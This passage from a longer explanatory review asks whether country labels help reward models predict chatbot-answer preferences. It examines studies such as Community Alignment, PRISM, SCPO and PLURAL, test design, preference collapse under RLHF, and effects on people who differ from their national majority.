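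Another check, which doesn't require retraining the model, is to swap the labels at test time. *Silicon sampling* included a condition like this, giving every simulated respondent from the 30 countries the name of a wrong country. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on the specific country. But that doesn't show that the right label is better than none, because a wrong label may make predictions worse than no label would.

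Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn these comparisons into a standard for each group. A group's predictions should be at least as accurate with its own label as with no label or with any other group's label. In one of their examples, adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea reduced overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9%. If a reward model predicts Chileans' choices better when they are labelled as Mexicans, the developer should not use the Chilean label as it stands.

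#### Could the test have found an effect?

If adding country doesn't improve predictions, country may not matter, or the test may be too weak to detect its effect. A developer can check the test by planting a known preference in the data. When Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from their individual parts on PRISM, they altered the data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so their method could detect a difference of that strength. A developer could plant a country preference instead, preferably a weak one, since real differences between countries are likely to be much smaller.

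Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting error can make a model seem better at predicting preferences than it is. In the published code for an earlier method, the rejected answers contained brackets and quotation marks that the chosen answers lacked, so a model could pick the chosen answer about 98% of the time from the punctuation alone. After the team corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%.

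The test also has to be large enough. Suppose one prompt in ten resembles the first prompt in the earlier table, and on the rest the national majorities agree. The label then raises overall accuracy by one percentage point. A developer would need about 4,000 independent test comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, and more if each user supplies several comparisons. Results for single countries are much less certain. In the split that Oh and colleagues used, Israel would have had only seven to nine test users, depending on whether they counted people by birthplace or residence.

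#### Results by topic

In that example, the label improves predictions by ten percentage points on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the others, so the overall gain is only one point. A developer who looked only at the overall gain might drop the label everywhere, or apply it to requests for recipes and computer code, where it could only add noise.

Results by topic would show where a country label helps. *PALMs* (2026), which predicts preferences using written rationales about traits such as personality and values, found the largest improvements on social topics, including religious beliefs, law, philosophy and politics. The method uses more than country, so this doesn't directly measure the label's effect, but surveys also find large national differences on these topics. The developer should choose the topics before seeing the results, because among 20 topics on which the label has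 no effect, one will probably show a significant gain or loss by chance. For each topic, the most useful figure to report next to accuracy is the proportion of users in countries where the majority preference is the opposite of the overall majority's, since the label can change the answer only for them.

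## What country predicts about preferences between chatbot answers

Surveys of values can't show whether a French user and an Indian user would choose different chatbot answers, but a few studies test this more directly. They find wide disagreement within countries. Their evidence of differences between countries is weaker, partly because none of the training experiments compared a country's own data with a similar amount of data from elsewhere.

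### Everyday prompts in five countries

The largest direct comparison is a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before building their Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts were ordinary requests, such as ideas for a story, tips for public speaking or help with talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 randomly selected prompts and chose among four answers to each.

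Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, wrote all four answers to each prompt. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted it to write from different value perspectives, then picked one answer from each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer. The dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions for 70% of the prompts, and either individualism versus collectivism or views of gender roles for the rest.

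The researchers gave a secular-rational or self-expression answer a score of 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. They then averaged the scores of the answers each participant chose, excluding the default answer. The distributions looked much the same in all five countries. Most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly within each of the four quadrants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions don't explain variation across countries on these prompts, even though they explain a lot of it in the World Values Survey.

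They suspect the prompts were too mundane to bring out national differences. Answering a survey question about abortion requires a moral judgement, while someone who wants productivity tips may care only about whether the tips work.

The similarity between countries is better established than the spread within them. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, or seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. That leaves a typical American with about three choices per dimension, and a typical Indian with four or five, once default answers are excluded. If everyone made three choices per dimension at random among the three remaining answers, about 55% would still land inside one of the quadrants. Some of the spread within countries must therefore be noise, which would mostly cancel out in national averages based on 3,000 people.

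The result may not hold for prompts about religion, sexuality or family roles, where surveys find the largest national differences. None of the five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. Llama generated every answer, so the "traditional" ones show only how one model expresses traditional values in two or three sentences. Participants may have found some of these answers unconvincing even when they shared the values behind them.

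### A country difference in the default answer

The main analysis excluded the default answer, so it missed a clear difference between countries. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

If each choice counts as either "default" or "not default", these figures imply a between-country share of only about 3%. Without knowing a person's country, the best guess is "not default", which is right 51% of the time. Knowing the country still raises accuracy to 57%, because majorities in the United States, Italy and France chose the default.

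Even so, the country label might not change which answer a chatbot should give. In India, the default answer received 35% of the choices and the other three together received 65%. If those three were equally popular, each received about 22%, and the default was still the most popular single answer, as it was in the other four countries.

It isn't clear why Americans liked the default so much more than Indians did. Most default answers leaned toward self-expression or secular-rational values, so values may be part of the reason. But Llama wrote them under a different instruction from the other three, and their style may have differed too. Americans read the original English, while the French, Italians, Brazilians and half of the Indians read translations. If translation caused the gap, the user's language would be a better input to a reward model than their country.

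### Similar answers hide preferences

Zhang and colleagues could observe disagreement about values because they made sure the answers differed in values. In most preference datasets, a language model writes each answer independently, which seldom produces religious answers.

Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they all lean the same way. The researchers gave their prompts to 21 models, and in English almost all of them scored in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of the human participants scored within the range the models covered. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values.

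A large difference between countries can almost disappear when most of the answers people compare are similar. In the example at the start, 80% of people in one country and 30% in the other preferred the faith-based reply. Suppose that only 15% of comparisons offer a choice between a faith-based and a secular reply. In the rest, both replies are secular and so alike that people choose at random. The more religious reply is then chosen 54.5% of the time in the first country and 47% in the second. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 7.5, and the between-country share falls from 25% to 0.6%.

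Differences between individuals shrink too. A person who always wants the faith-based reply would choose the more religious option in only 57.5% of these comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from indifference without a lot of data. If a country label doesn't help predict choices on a dataset like this, people in different countries may want the same things, or the dataset may contain few comparisons on which they would disagree.

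Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters for training. They took prompts from PRISM and replaced the human choices with GPT-4o's, telling it to pick the answer that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values, so the training data contained a strong and consistent preference. They trained Llama models on these choices and checked how often the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's.

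When the candidate answers were sampled independently, fine-tuning barely helped, and the fine-tuned models won only about half of the comparisons. This was true even with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". With those candidates, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time.

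This technique is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of candidate sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference as GPT-4o labels it. Those labels may not quite match what people mean by traditional values.

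Community Alignment uses this technique. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people compared the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap makes it better suited than most datasets to measuring how much people disagree about the same answers. But more varied training data won't help users if the finished chatbot still writes only one kind of answer. For example, a reward model that correctly predicts who wants a faith-based reply can't select one if all the candidates are secular.

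### Regional differences in PRISM

PRISM covers more countries than Community Alignment, and more contentious topics. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country would disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. These two answers were more alike than the opening ones, so ratings from the later turns are weaker evidence of what people want.

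The models' ranking varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B was seven places lower among participants from Asia, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans.

These shifts are weak evidence of national preferences. As described above, rankings from random groups of 100 participants changed considerably by chance, and PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, so the result for "Africa" is mostly about one country.

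People in different regions also talked about different topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and some models did much better on controversial topics than on other topics. Kirk and colleagues reduced the effect of these differences by ranking the models on a subset with equal numbers of each type of conversation. But controversial conversations in Chile may still be about different subjects from those in Israel, so a model's regional rank may partly reflect how well it handles the local subjects.

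PRISM's evidence of disagreement among individuals is stronger. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among participants who had independently asked almost the same question. One such group, which asked whether God exists, had seven religious and seven non-religious members. In the representative American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being rated highest in the opening turn. If a developer chose any one of the 21 models for all Americans, more than half of users would usually have liked another model's answer at least as much.

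### Training a reward model for one country

Oh and colleagues used PRISM to train reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), tries to focus training on what is distinctive about each country's preferences.

#### The filter and the weights

SCPO begins with a global reward model, which scores both answers in each of a country's comparisons. Let $p$ be the probability that the global model gives to the answer the annotator actually chose. SCPO keeps the comparison only if

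$$p < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\tau$ is 0.5, only comparisons where the global model favoured the wrong answer remain. With the tuned value of 0.7, SCPO also keeps those where the global model was right but not very confident, which left 58% of the data for the older of the two reward models tested.

Each remaining comparison then gets a weight,

$$W = \min\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\, 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

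which multiplies its penalty during training. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights more equal. The table shows what happens to five comparisons when $\tau$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 1.

| Global model's probability for the chosen answer | Kept? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | No | – |
| 0.60 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 |

SCPO therefore learns mainly from comparisons that are nearly tied. Oh and colleagues reason that an annotator's slight disagreement with the global model may reflect a subtle cultural difference, while a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. (Their written definition calls a comparison "divergent" when $p$ is high, but their formulas give the lowest weights when $p$ is low, as their reasoning requires.) The weights also reduce the influence of sincere but unusual preferences, which is a problem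 for minorities within a country.

#### What country training added

The researchers tested SCPO with two global reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the newer, larger Tülu 3. The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of people left out of the training data, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no country training | 58.55% | 62.55% |
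| All of the country's comparisons | 62.12% | 62.86% |
| Filter only | 46.87% | 39.11% |
| Weights only | 61.13% | 63.01% |
| Filter and weights | 62.72% | 61.36% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.42% | 61.79% |

The filter does badly on its own, probably because a model trained only on the global model's mistakes learns to reverse its judgements, including the correct ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a country's comparisons raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy by 3.57 percentage points, but Tülu 3's by only 0.31. Even without country training, Tülu 3 was slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned OpenAssistant model. This suggests that much of what the older model learned from the country data was what people generally like, which Tülu 3 could already predict. Alternatively, Tülu 3 may need more data to learn a country's preferences because it is the larger model.

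The results for individual countries don't show a consistent benefit either. Fine-tuning raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy in Mexico by 9.3 points, but Tülu 3's by only 0.6. In South Africa, it lowered both models' accuracy. Tülu 3's small average gain came entirely from New Zealand, and its average over the other six countries fell slightly.

#### Few test users and a missing control

Oh and colleagues don't state the number of test users. PRISM has between 54 and 86 residents of each of the seven countries, so holding out 15% leaves roughly eight to 13 test users per country and about 70 in total. The published percentages are consistent with about 122 test comparisons for Mexico and 462 for Chile. If each of the 122 comparisons came from a different person, Mexico's accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about nine points. They came from about ten people, so the true margin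 is probably wider. The paper's error bars reflect only variation across repeated training runs, not the choice of test users.

The tuned result of 63.42% may also be slightly too high, because the tuned values of $\tau$ and $\beta$ are the ones that gave the highest average accuracy of those the researchers tried on the test comparisons. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of comparisons for choosing them.

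The most important omission is a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons from other countries, which a fair test of the country label would need. The researchers did control for the amount of data by keeping the same weights but replacing SCPO's filter with a random selection of the same size. Average accuracy was 60.26% with random selection and 63.73% with the filter, which is evidence that the filter picks more useful comparisons from a country's data. But both models were trained on data from the same country, so the control can't show whether Chilean data predicts Chilean choices better than Canadian data would.

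In a rough comparison, the country models have no obvious advantage over a global model. The global model in *PEBS*, trained on pooled PRISM data without country labels, picked new participants' preferred answer 64% of the time. The two studies used different test users and comparisons, so this doesn't show that pooling is better.

#### "True country-specific" preferences

Oh and colleagues also tested their models on "true country-specific" preferences, their term for comparisons where the global model favoured the answer that the annotator rejected. The term is misleading, and they warn against reading these preferences as authentic cultural values. A global model makes mistakes about people in every country, and some of these mistakes come from individual taste or careless ratings. One of the paper's examples of strong disagreement is an answer about cheesecake that ends in a stray piece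 of computer code.

In another test, the reward models scored the possible answers to survey questions collected by Durmus and colleagues, and the researchers compared the scores with people's answers in each country. The average similarity rose from 83.0% for the global model to 89.7% for SCPO. But the test covered only four countries, chosen because SCPO had done best there on PRISM, and in one of them, Australia, similarity fell slightly. The test also didn't compare each country's model with other countries' answers, so it can't rule out that training simply made the scores less extreme, which could have moved them closer to the spread of answers in any country.

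### Answers that people find typical of their country

The best evidence for country training comes from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). They created preference data for many countries from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, to avoid recruiting annotators in each country. The first release covers 100 respondents from each of 20 countries.

For each respondent, a language model received a demographic profile and the answers to a group of related survey questions. It then wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the respondent's values and one that didn't. For a respondent who put family ahead of work, for example, the request might be about whether to take a promotion in another city. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, which Agarwal and colleagues used to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan,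 Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They trained each version directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

They then showed people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from their country's version, without saying which was which. The probability of choosing the country's version was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. In Brazil it was 0.58, which was not significantly different from chance. The researchers also compared their models with ones trained on Community Alignment. The probability of choosing PLURAL's answer was 0.62 in India, but the results for Brazil (0.52) and for the two countries together (0.57) were not significant.

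These figures come from asking evaluators which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which one they wanted themselves. Agarwal and colleagues chose this wording because they couldn't recruit representative samples, and because they think cultural alignment concerns a population's tendencies, not any one person's values. But if 60% of a country's people prefer one answer and everyone knows it, all of them could call that answer typical, including the 40% who prefer the other.

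The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' answers had the largest gaps in automated scores, and showed each evaluator ten of them. The advantage would probably be smaller on randomly chosen prompts.

An automated test had similar results. Agarwal and colleagues gave each model 900 dilemmas to place it on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much a society rewards performance or accepts unequal power. They then compared its position with the country's in GLOBE, a survey of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was significant.

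As with SCPO, however, it isn't clear how much of the improvement is specific to each country. The five trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' actual GLOBE profiles, so much of the training may have moved all five in the same direction, away from the original model's values. If so, Indian evaluators might also have found the Malaysian model's answers more typical of India than the original model's. Showing evaluators answers from another country's model would test this.

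PLURAL's results are still useful to a developer who wants a chatbot to understand the society around a user, as in the earlier example of the woman in Pakistan who wants to tell her family about a divorce. But the evaluation didn't measure whether she would prefer an answer that reflects typical local values.

### Naming the country in a prompt

A developer can also state the user's country in the prompt, without training the model. In the experiment described earlier, Wedgwood and colleagues found that this made a model's survey answers hardly any closer to those of people in that country, but that asking it to predict how someone from there would answer worked better.

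Their distance measure translates roughly into predictive accuracy. Each model gave one answer per question, so on a yes–no question the distance is the proportion of respondents who gave the other answer. GPT-5.4's improvement of 0.073 when forecasting therefore means that about seven more people in every 100 shared its answer. When the prompt only stated the user's country, the improvement was less than one person in 100. These figures are approximate because many questions used scales on which a near miss counts as partly right.

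The distance can't fall to zero unless everyone in a country agrees. If 60% of people say yes, a model that correctly forecasts the majority answer is still at a distance of 0.4. Some of the distance that remains after forecasting therefore comes from disagreement within the country, which no country label could remove.

The improvement was largest for religion, in line with the surveys. On questions about religion and science, GPT-5.4's distance fell by 0.187, and all four models improved. They did worse on questions about institutions and democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and did not predict the high level of trust in China. A country label in a prompt is useful only if the model has accurate information about that country.

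The effect also varied by country, and tended to be largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China and smallest for the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4's distance fell by only 0.010 for the United Kingdom, and Qwen3-235B's forecasts for all three countries were worse than its answers without a country. The models' usual answers probably already resemble those of British and North American respondents, so there is less to correct. The label may be most useful for keeping a chatbot from assuming that a Jordanian user has typical American values, and least useful for distinguishing Canadians from Britons.

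How much the country adds also depends on what other information the model is given. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) had language models play individual survey respondents in ten countries and compared the average answers with each country's actual averages. Some models received a respondent's age, gender, education and similar traits. Others received a description of the respondent's values, written from their answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Adding nationality reduced the error a lot when the model had only demographic traits, but only modestly when it had the description of values.

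Nine of the ten countries were at the edges of the Inglehart-Welzel map, where nationality should be especially informative. But the descriptions covered the same values that the map is based on, so they already contained much of the information nationality could provide. Abels and colleagues also tested predictions only for whole populations, and they caution that success at this doesn't mean individuals can be predicted well.

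## What happens to people who differ from their national majority

A reward model can predict the choices of people in a country more accurately on average and still serve some of them worse than before. They are the country's internal minority, people whose preferences differ from those of most of their compatriots, whether or not they belong to an ethnic or religious minority.

Suppose 55% of users worldwide prefer the secular reply to the message about a loss, but 70% of users in country A prefer the faith-based one. A global reward model scores the secular reply higher, so a system that always serves the higher-scoring reply satisfies only 30% of users in country A. If the model also takes the country as an input, it scores the faith-based reply higher for country A, and the system satisfies 70% of users there. The net gain is 40 percentage points, because out of every 100 users in country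 A, 70 gain the reply they prefer and 30 lose it.

The country model can't distinguish those 30 users from their compatriots, so their comparisons only reduce the faith-based reply's lead to about 0.85 points.

### How training enlarges a majority

A lead of 0.85 points represents a 70–30 split, but a chatbot trained on the scores won't usually divide its replies 70–30. Standard training rewards the chatbot for high-scoring replies and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this leads when there are two possible replies. If a proportion $p$ of raters prefer reply $y$, the fully trained chatbot gives it with probability

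$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that reply and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the proportions to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows the result for a starting model that gives both replies equally often.

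| People who prefer the reply | How often the chatbot gives it, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a worldwide majority of 55% preferring secular replies leaves 12% of replies faith-based, while a national majority of 70% preferring faith-based replies leaves only about one reply in 4,800 secular. Country conditioning can therefore reduce variety more than global training, because national majorities are often larger than the worldwide one.

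The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the faith-based reply only once in 10,000 times, the same training in country A raises the rate to only 32%, so the model still serves even the national majority badly.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard training described here.) They showed that the bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so collecting more data from country A wouldn't remove it. Stopping the training early weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

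Both teams propose changing the penalty so that the chatbot keeps more variety in its replies. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, this change reduced the mismatch between a chatbot's output and the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for another. But variety alone doesn't match replies to users. If the chatbot in country A gave the faith-based reply at random 70% of the time, the internal minority would get its preferred reply 30% of the time instead of almost never. The majority would get its preferred reply only 70% of the time, and the average across both groups would fall from 70% to 58%.

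Favouring the majority can also be useful when disagreement comes from random error, because a model that reproduced the disagreement would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that researchers attribute much of this to random error.

### Strength of preference

Counting satisfied users treats every preference as equally strong. Suppose that each of the 70 people in country A's majority gains one unit of benefit when the system switches to the faith-based reply, and each of the other 30 loses three. Total benefit falls by 20 units, even though the system now satisfies 70 people instead of 30. Someone who has left a religion might mind a religious reply much more than most believers mind a secular one, though the reverse is also possible.

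If a proportion $p$ of a country's people are in the majority, switching to their preferred reply raises the total only if the minority's average loss is less than $p/(1-p)$ times the majority's average gain. The limit is 2.3 times for a 70% majority. For a 55% majority it is only 1.2 times, so the total can fall even when the minority's average loss is slightly larger than the majority's average gain.

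A comparison records which reply someone chose but not how much they cared. If people always chose the reply they preferred, the data would show the same 70–30 split whether the minority stood to lose three units or almost nothing.

Real choices are less consistent, and how consistent they are gives some information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with one unit of benefit equal to one point. People in the majority then choose the faith-based reply 73% of the time, and people in the minority choose the secular one 95% of the time. The faith-based reply wins 53% of all comparisons instead of 70%, so a reward model still ranks it first, even though the secular reply brings more benefit in total.

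Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They divide the highest average benefit that any single policy could achieve by the average benefit that a training method achieves, and call the ratio distortion. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any method there are populations in which distortion is at least about

$$\frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

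where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. At $b = 5$, someone with the strongest possible preference chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives 2.5. Even the best method could then deliver only about 40% of the achievable benefit. For large $b$, the worst case for standard reward-model training is at least about twice as bad. These are limits for the least favourable populations, so they don't predict what would happen in country A.

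More comparisons of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows that no method using only records of which answer was better can always select the best available model. Researchers have suggested collecting other information:

- *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons by the same person. In the example, these would separate people who choose their preferred reply 73% of the time from those who do so 95% of the time. In practice, people may simply remember and repeat their first answer.
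- *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose, because a standard model of decision-making predicts that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. But someone reading in a second language may also be slow.
- Ratings on a scale, like those in PRISM, measure strength more directly, although people use rating scales differently.

All three methods still have to assume that one person's strong preference is comparable with another's.

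A developer could also limit how much any one person loses. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare each person's benefit with what they would get if the system chose between two answers at random. Using preferences from Community Alignment, they found that standard training left some people worse off than random choice would, as did even a system that maximised total benefit. Limiting the harm to individuals lowered the average benefit.

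On a single prompt with two opposed groups, only a coin toss leaves nobody below that baseline. Across many prompts, a person's gains on some can offset their losses on others, but only if the same people don't lose every time. If a different, randomly chosen 30% of users were in the minority on each of ten prompts, only about 1% of users would lose on seven or more, whereas if the minority were the same 30% each time, they would lose on all ten. Views on religion, sexuality and family roles tend to go together, so some users will lose repeatedly on these topics.

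### Two meanings of "minority"

Papers on cultural alignment sometimes use "minority" to mean a whole country. For Oh and colleagues, the minorities are the seven countries, including Chile and Mexico, for which they trained reward models. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they regard them as representing majority opinion. By this definition, a devout Chilean and a secular Chilean belong to the same minority, and a model can score better for "the minority" while serving one of them worse.

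The SCPO method treats people within a country differently depending on whether they agree with the global model. The filter drops comparisons in which the global model already favours the chosen answer, and the weights reduce the influence of choices that contradict the global model. In 100 comparisons from country A, 70 people chose the faith-based reply and 30 chose the secular one. The table shows how much of the remaining training weight supports the faith-based reply after applying the filter and the weights to these comparisons.

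| Training data | Global model gives the secular reply a 55% chance | Global model gives it a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 70% | 70% |
| Weights only | 66% | 21% |
| Filter and weights, threshold 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Filter and weights, tuned (threshold 0.7) | 66% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes all 30 secular choices because the global model agrees with them. The remaining data make country A look unanimous. Using the weights without the filter has the opposite effect. If the global model strongly favours the secular reply, each faith-based choice counts for only 0.11, and the 30 secular choices outweigh the other 70.

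If 70 people in another country chose the secular reply and 30 the faith-based one, the 0.5 filter would drop the majority and keep, at reduced weight, only the 30 people who disagree with the global model. SCPO therefore doesn't consistently favour or harm internal minorities. These figures describe the training data for one prompt, and the final scores would also depend on the starting model and everything else it learned.

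Oh and colleagues warn that grouping people by country "risks obscuring the views of internal minorities". They also see the weights as a safeguard against using cultural alignment as an excuse to train on harmful content. But a hateful answer and a sincere religious one get the same weight if the global model scores them equally low.

### Better cultural alignment, less variety

Training on national data can also make a chatbot's answers more alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six language models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked each model to answer as particular people, described by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

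Training brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of real respondents on a 100-point scale. But it also reduced the average difference between the answers the models gave for people from different countries. That difference was between 17.5 and 31.2 points before training and below 11 afterwards for every model, compared with 37.9 for real respondents.

This measure shows that a model can match survey answers better overall while distinguishing less between a Nigerian and a Chinese respondent. Because it compares people from different countries, it doesn't directly show what happens to dissenters within a country. The number of different options a model used per question is more relevant to them. It fell from 2.1–2.7 to 1.1–1.7, while real respondents used 3.6.

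Flattening can also misrepresent the majority, because the models didn't always give the majority's answer. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of respondents had said they trusted them somewhat.

*Aligned but Flattened* also reports results for the worst-served group of Nigerians, and argues that training marginalises such groups across all the models. But after training on all 14 countries, the match with this group got worse for three of the six models and better for the other three. It got worse for all six, by 3% to 24%, only when the researchers left out the American and Australian data. The results could also exaggerate the harm if the researchers picked the group after seeing how the trained models performed.

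The experiment used supervised training on survey answers, without a reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with one. The concern about flattening extends beyond countries. *Aligned but Flattened* cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warn that language models used in place of human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups.

### Results for groups inside countries

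PRISM shows how a better average can hide a loss for a minority. Kirk and colleagues let small groups choose one chatbot for everybody, and drew some groups of 100 only from white Americans. The chatbots those groups chose tended to be better for the American population as a whole than the ones representative groups chose, but non-white people were worse off. The experiment used existing chatbots, so it doesn't show what training a new reward model would do.

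Religious and ethnic minorities also tend to agree less with chatbots. In the European data, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* found below-average agreement for Muslims, people outside the ethnic majority and people with a non-Western migration background. The average covers all 30 countries, so some of these gaps may reflect which countries these groups live in.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with the real answers of countries and of subgroups defined by age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. Its method had an average error of 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for subgroups. Part of the difference is probably noise, because a small subgroup's real answers vary more by chance. Simulating several perspectives within each group reduced the error by about a third for countries and by almost as much for subgroups.

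Results for subgroups can also reveal problems that overall scores miss. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) asked models to infer people's values from pictures and found two failures specific to people who looked Middle Eastern.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven publicly available reward models with the survey answers of 60 American demographic groups. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with strong political views relatively poorly. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was broadly similar across models. The chatbots in the European study, by contrast, agreed more with educated and wealthy people.

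The method may explain part of that contrast. Elle converted each model's scores into a predicted share for every survey answer. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores will predict nearly equal shares, which will be closest to the actual shares in whichever group is most divided.

Elle also tried naming the demographic group in the prompt and found no evidence that this reliably brought the scores closer to that group's opinions. Adding a country's name to the input of an existing reward model may therefore do little unless developers also train the model to use it.

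None of the studies described here scored a country-conditioned reward model separately on migrants, religious minorities or other groups within a country. Oh and colleagues report only national results, and they had so few test users that a 30% minority would be two to four people per country.

Community Alignment would suit such a test better. It has about 720 participants per country, so a 30% minority would contain more than 200 people, and groups of participants compared the same answers. A researcher could use half of the prompts to find people who often disagree with their compatriots, then compare how well the global and country models predict those people's choices on the other half. Using separate prompts matters because careless raters would otherwise look like dissenters.

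### A global model has a majority too

The case for country conditioning is that ignoring country doesn't protect minorities either. In the example, the global model gives 70% of users in country A the reply they don't want, because most users elsewhere prefer it. That majority may not represent the rest of the world, because some early studies recruited annotators from a narrow range of people.

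Suppose country A has 200 of every 1,000 users. If 55% of all users prefer the secular reply, about 61% of users outside country A must prefer it. Suppose that share is the same in every other country. If each system always serves the higher-scoring reply, the global model gives 450 of the 1,000 users the reply they didn't want, while the country model does so for 370, or 80 fewer. A country model that has learned each national majority correctly never gives more users the reply they didn't want than the global model does, by the accuracy formula above.

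The harm also falls on different people. The next table shows how often each group gets its preferred reply, calculated from the training formula with $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral starting model.

| Group | People per 1,000 users | Global model | Country model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, prefer faith-based | 140 | 12% | 99.98% |
| Country A, prefer secular | 60 | 88% | 0.02% |
| Elsewhere, prefer secular | 490 | 88% | 99% |
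| Elsewhere, prefer faith-based | 310 | 12% | 1% |
| All users | 1,000 | 54% | 63% |

The average rises by nine percentage points, and people whom the global model served badly gain the most. But both groups that differ from their national majority lose. The 310 people elsewhere who prefer the faith-based reply lose even though their national majority agrees with the worldwide one, because training on a 61% majority leaves less variety than training on a 55% majority.

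Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on how much people care. If the system always serves the higher-scoring reply and everyone's preferences are equally strong, 140 people gain and 60 lose the same amount each. If each of the 60 loses three times as much as each of the 140 gains, the total benefit falls. The 60 may also have fewer alternatives, since their schools, employers and relatives are more likely to share the national majority's view. But a global model would give most people in country A a reply they don't want, and might do so on many other prompts too.

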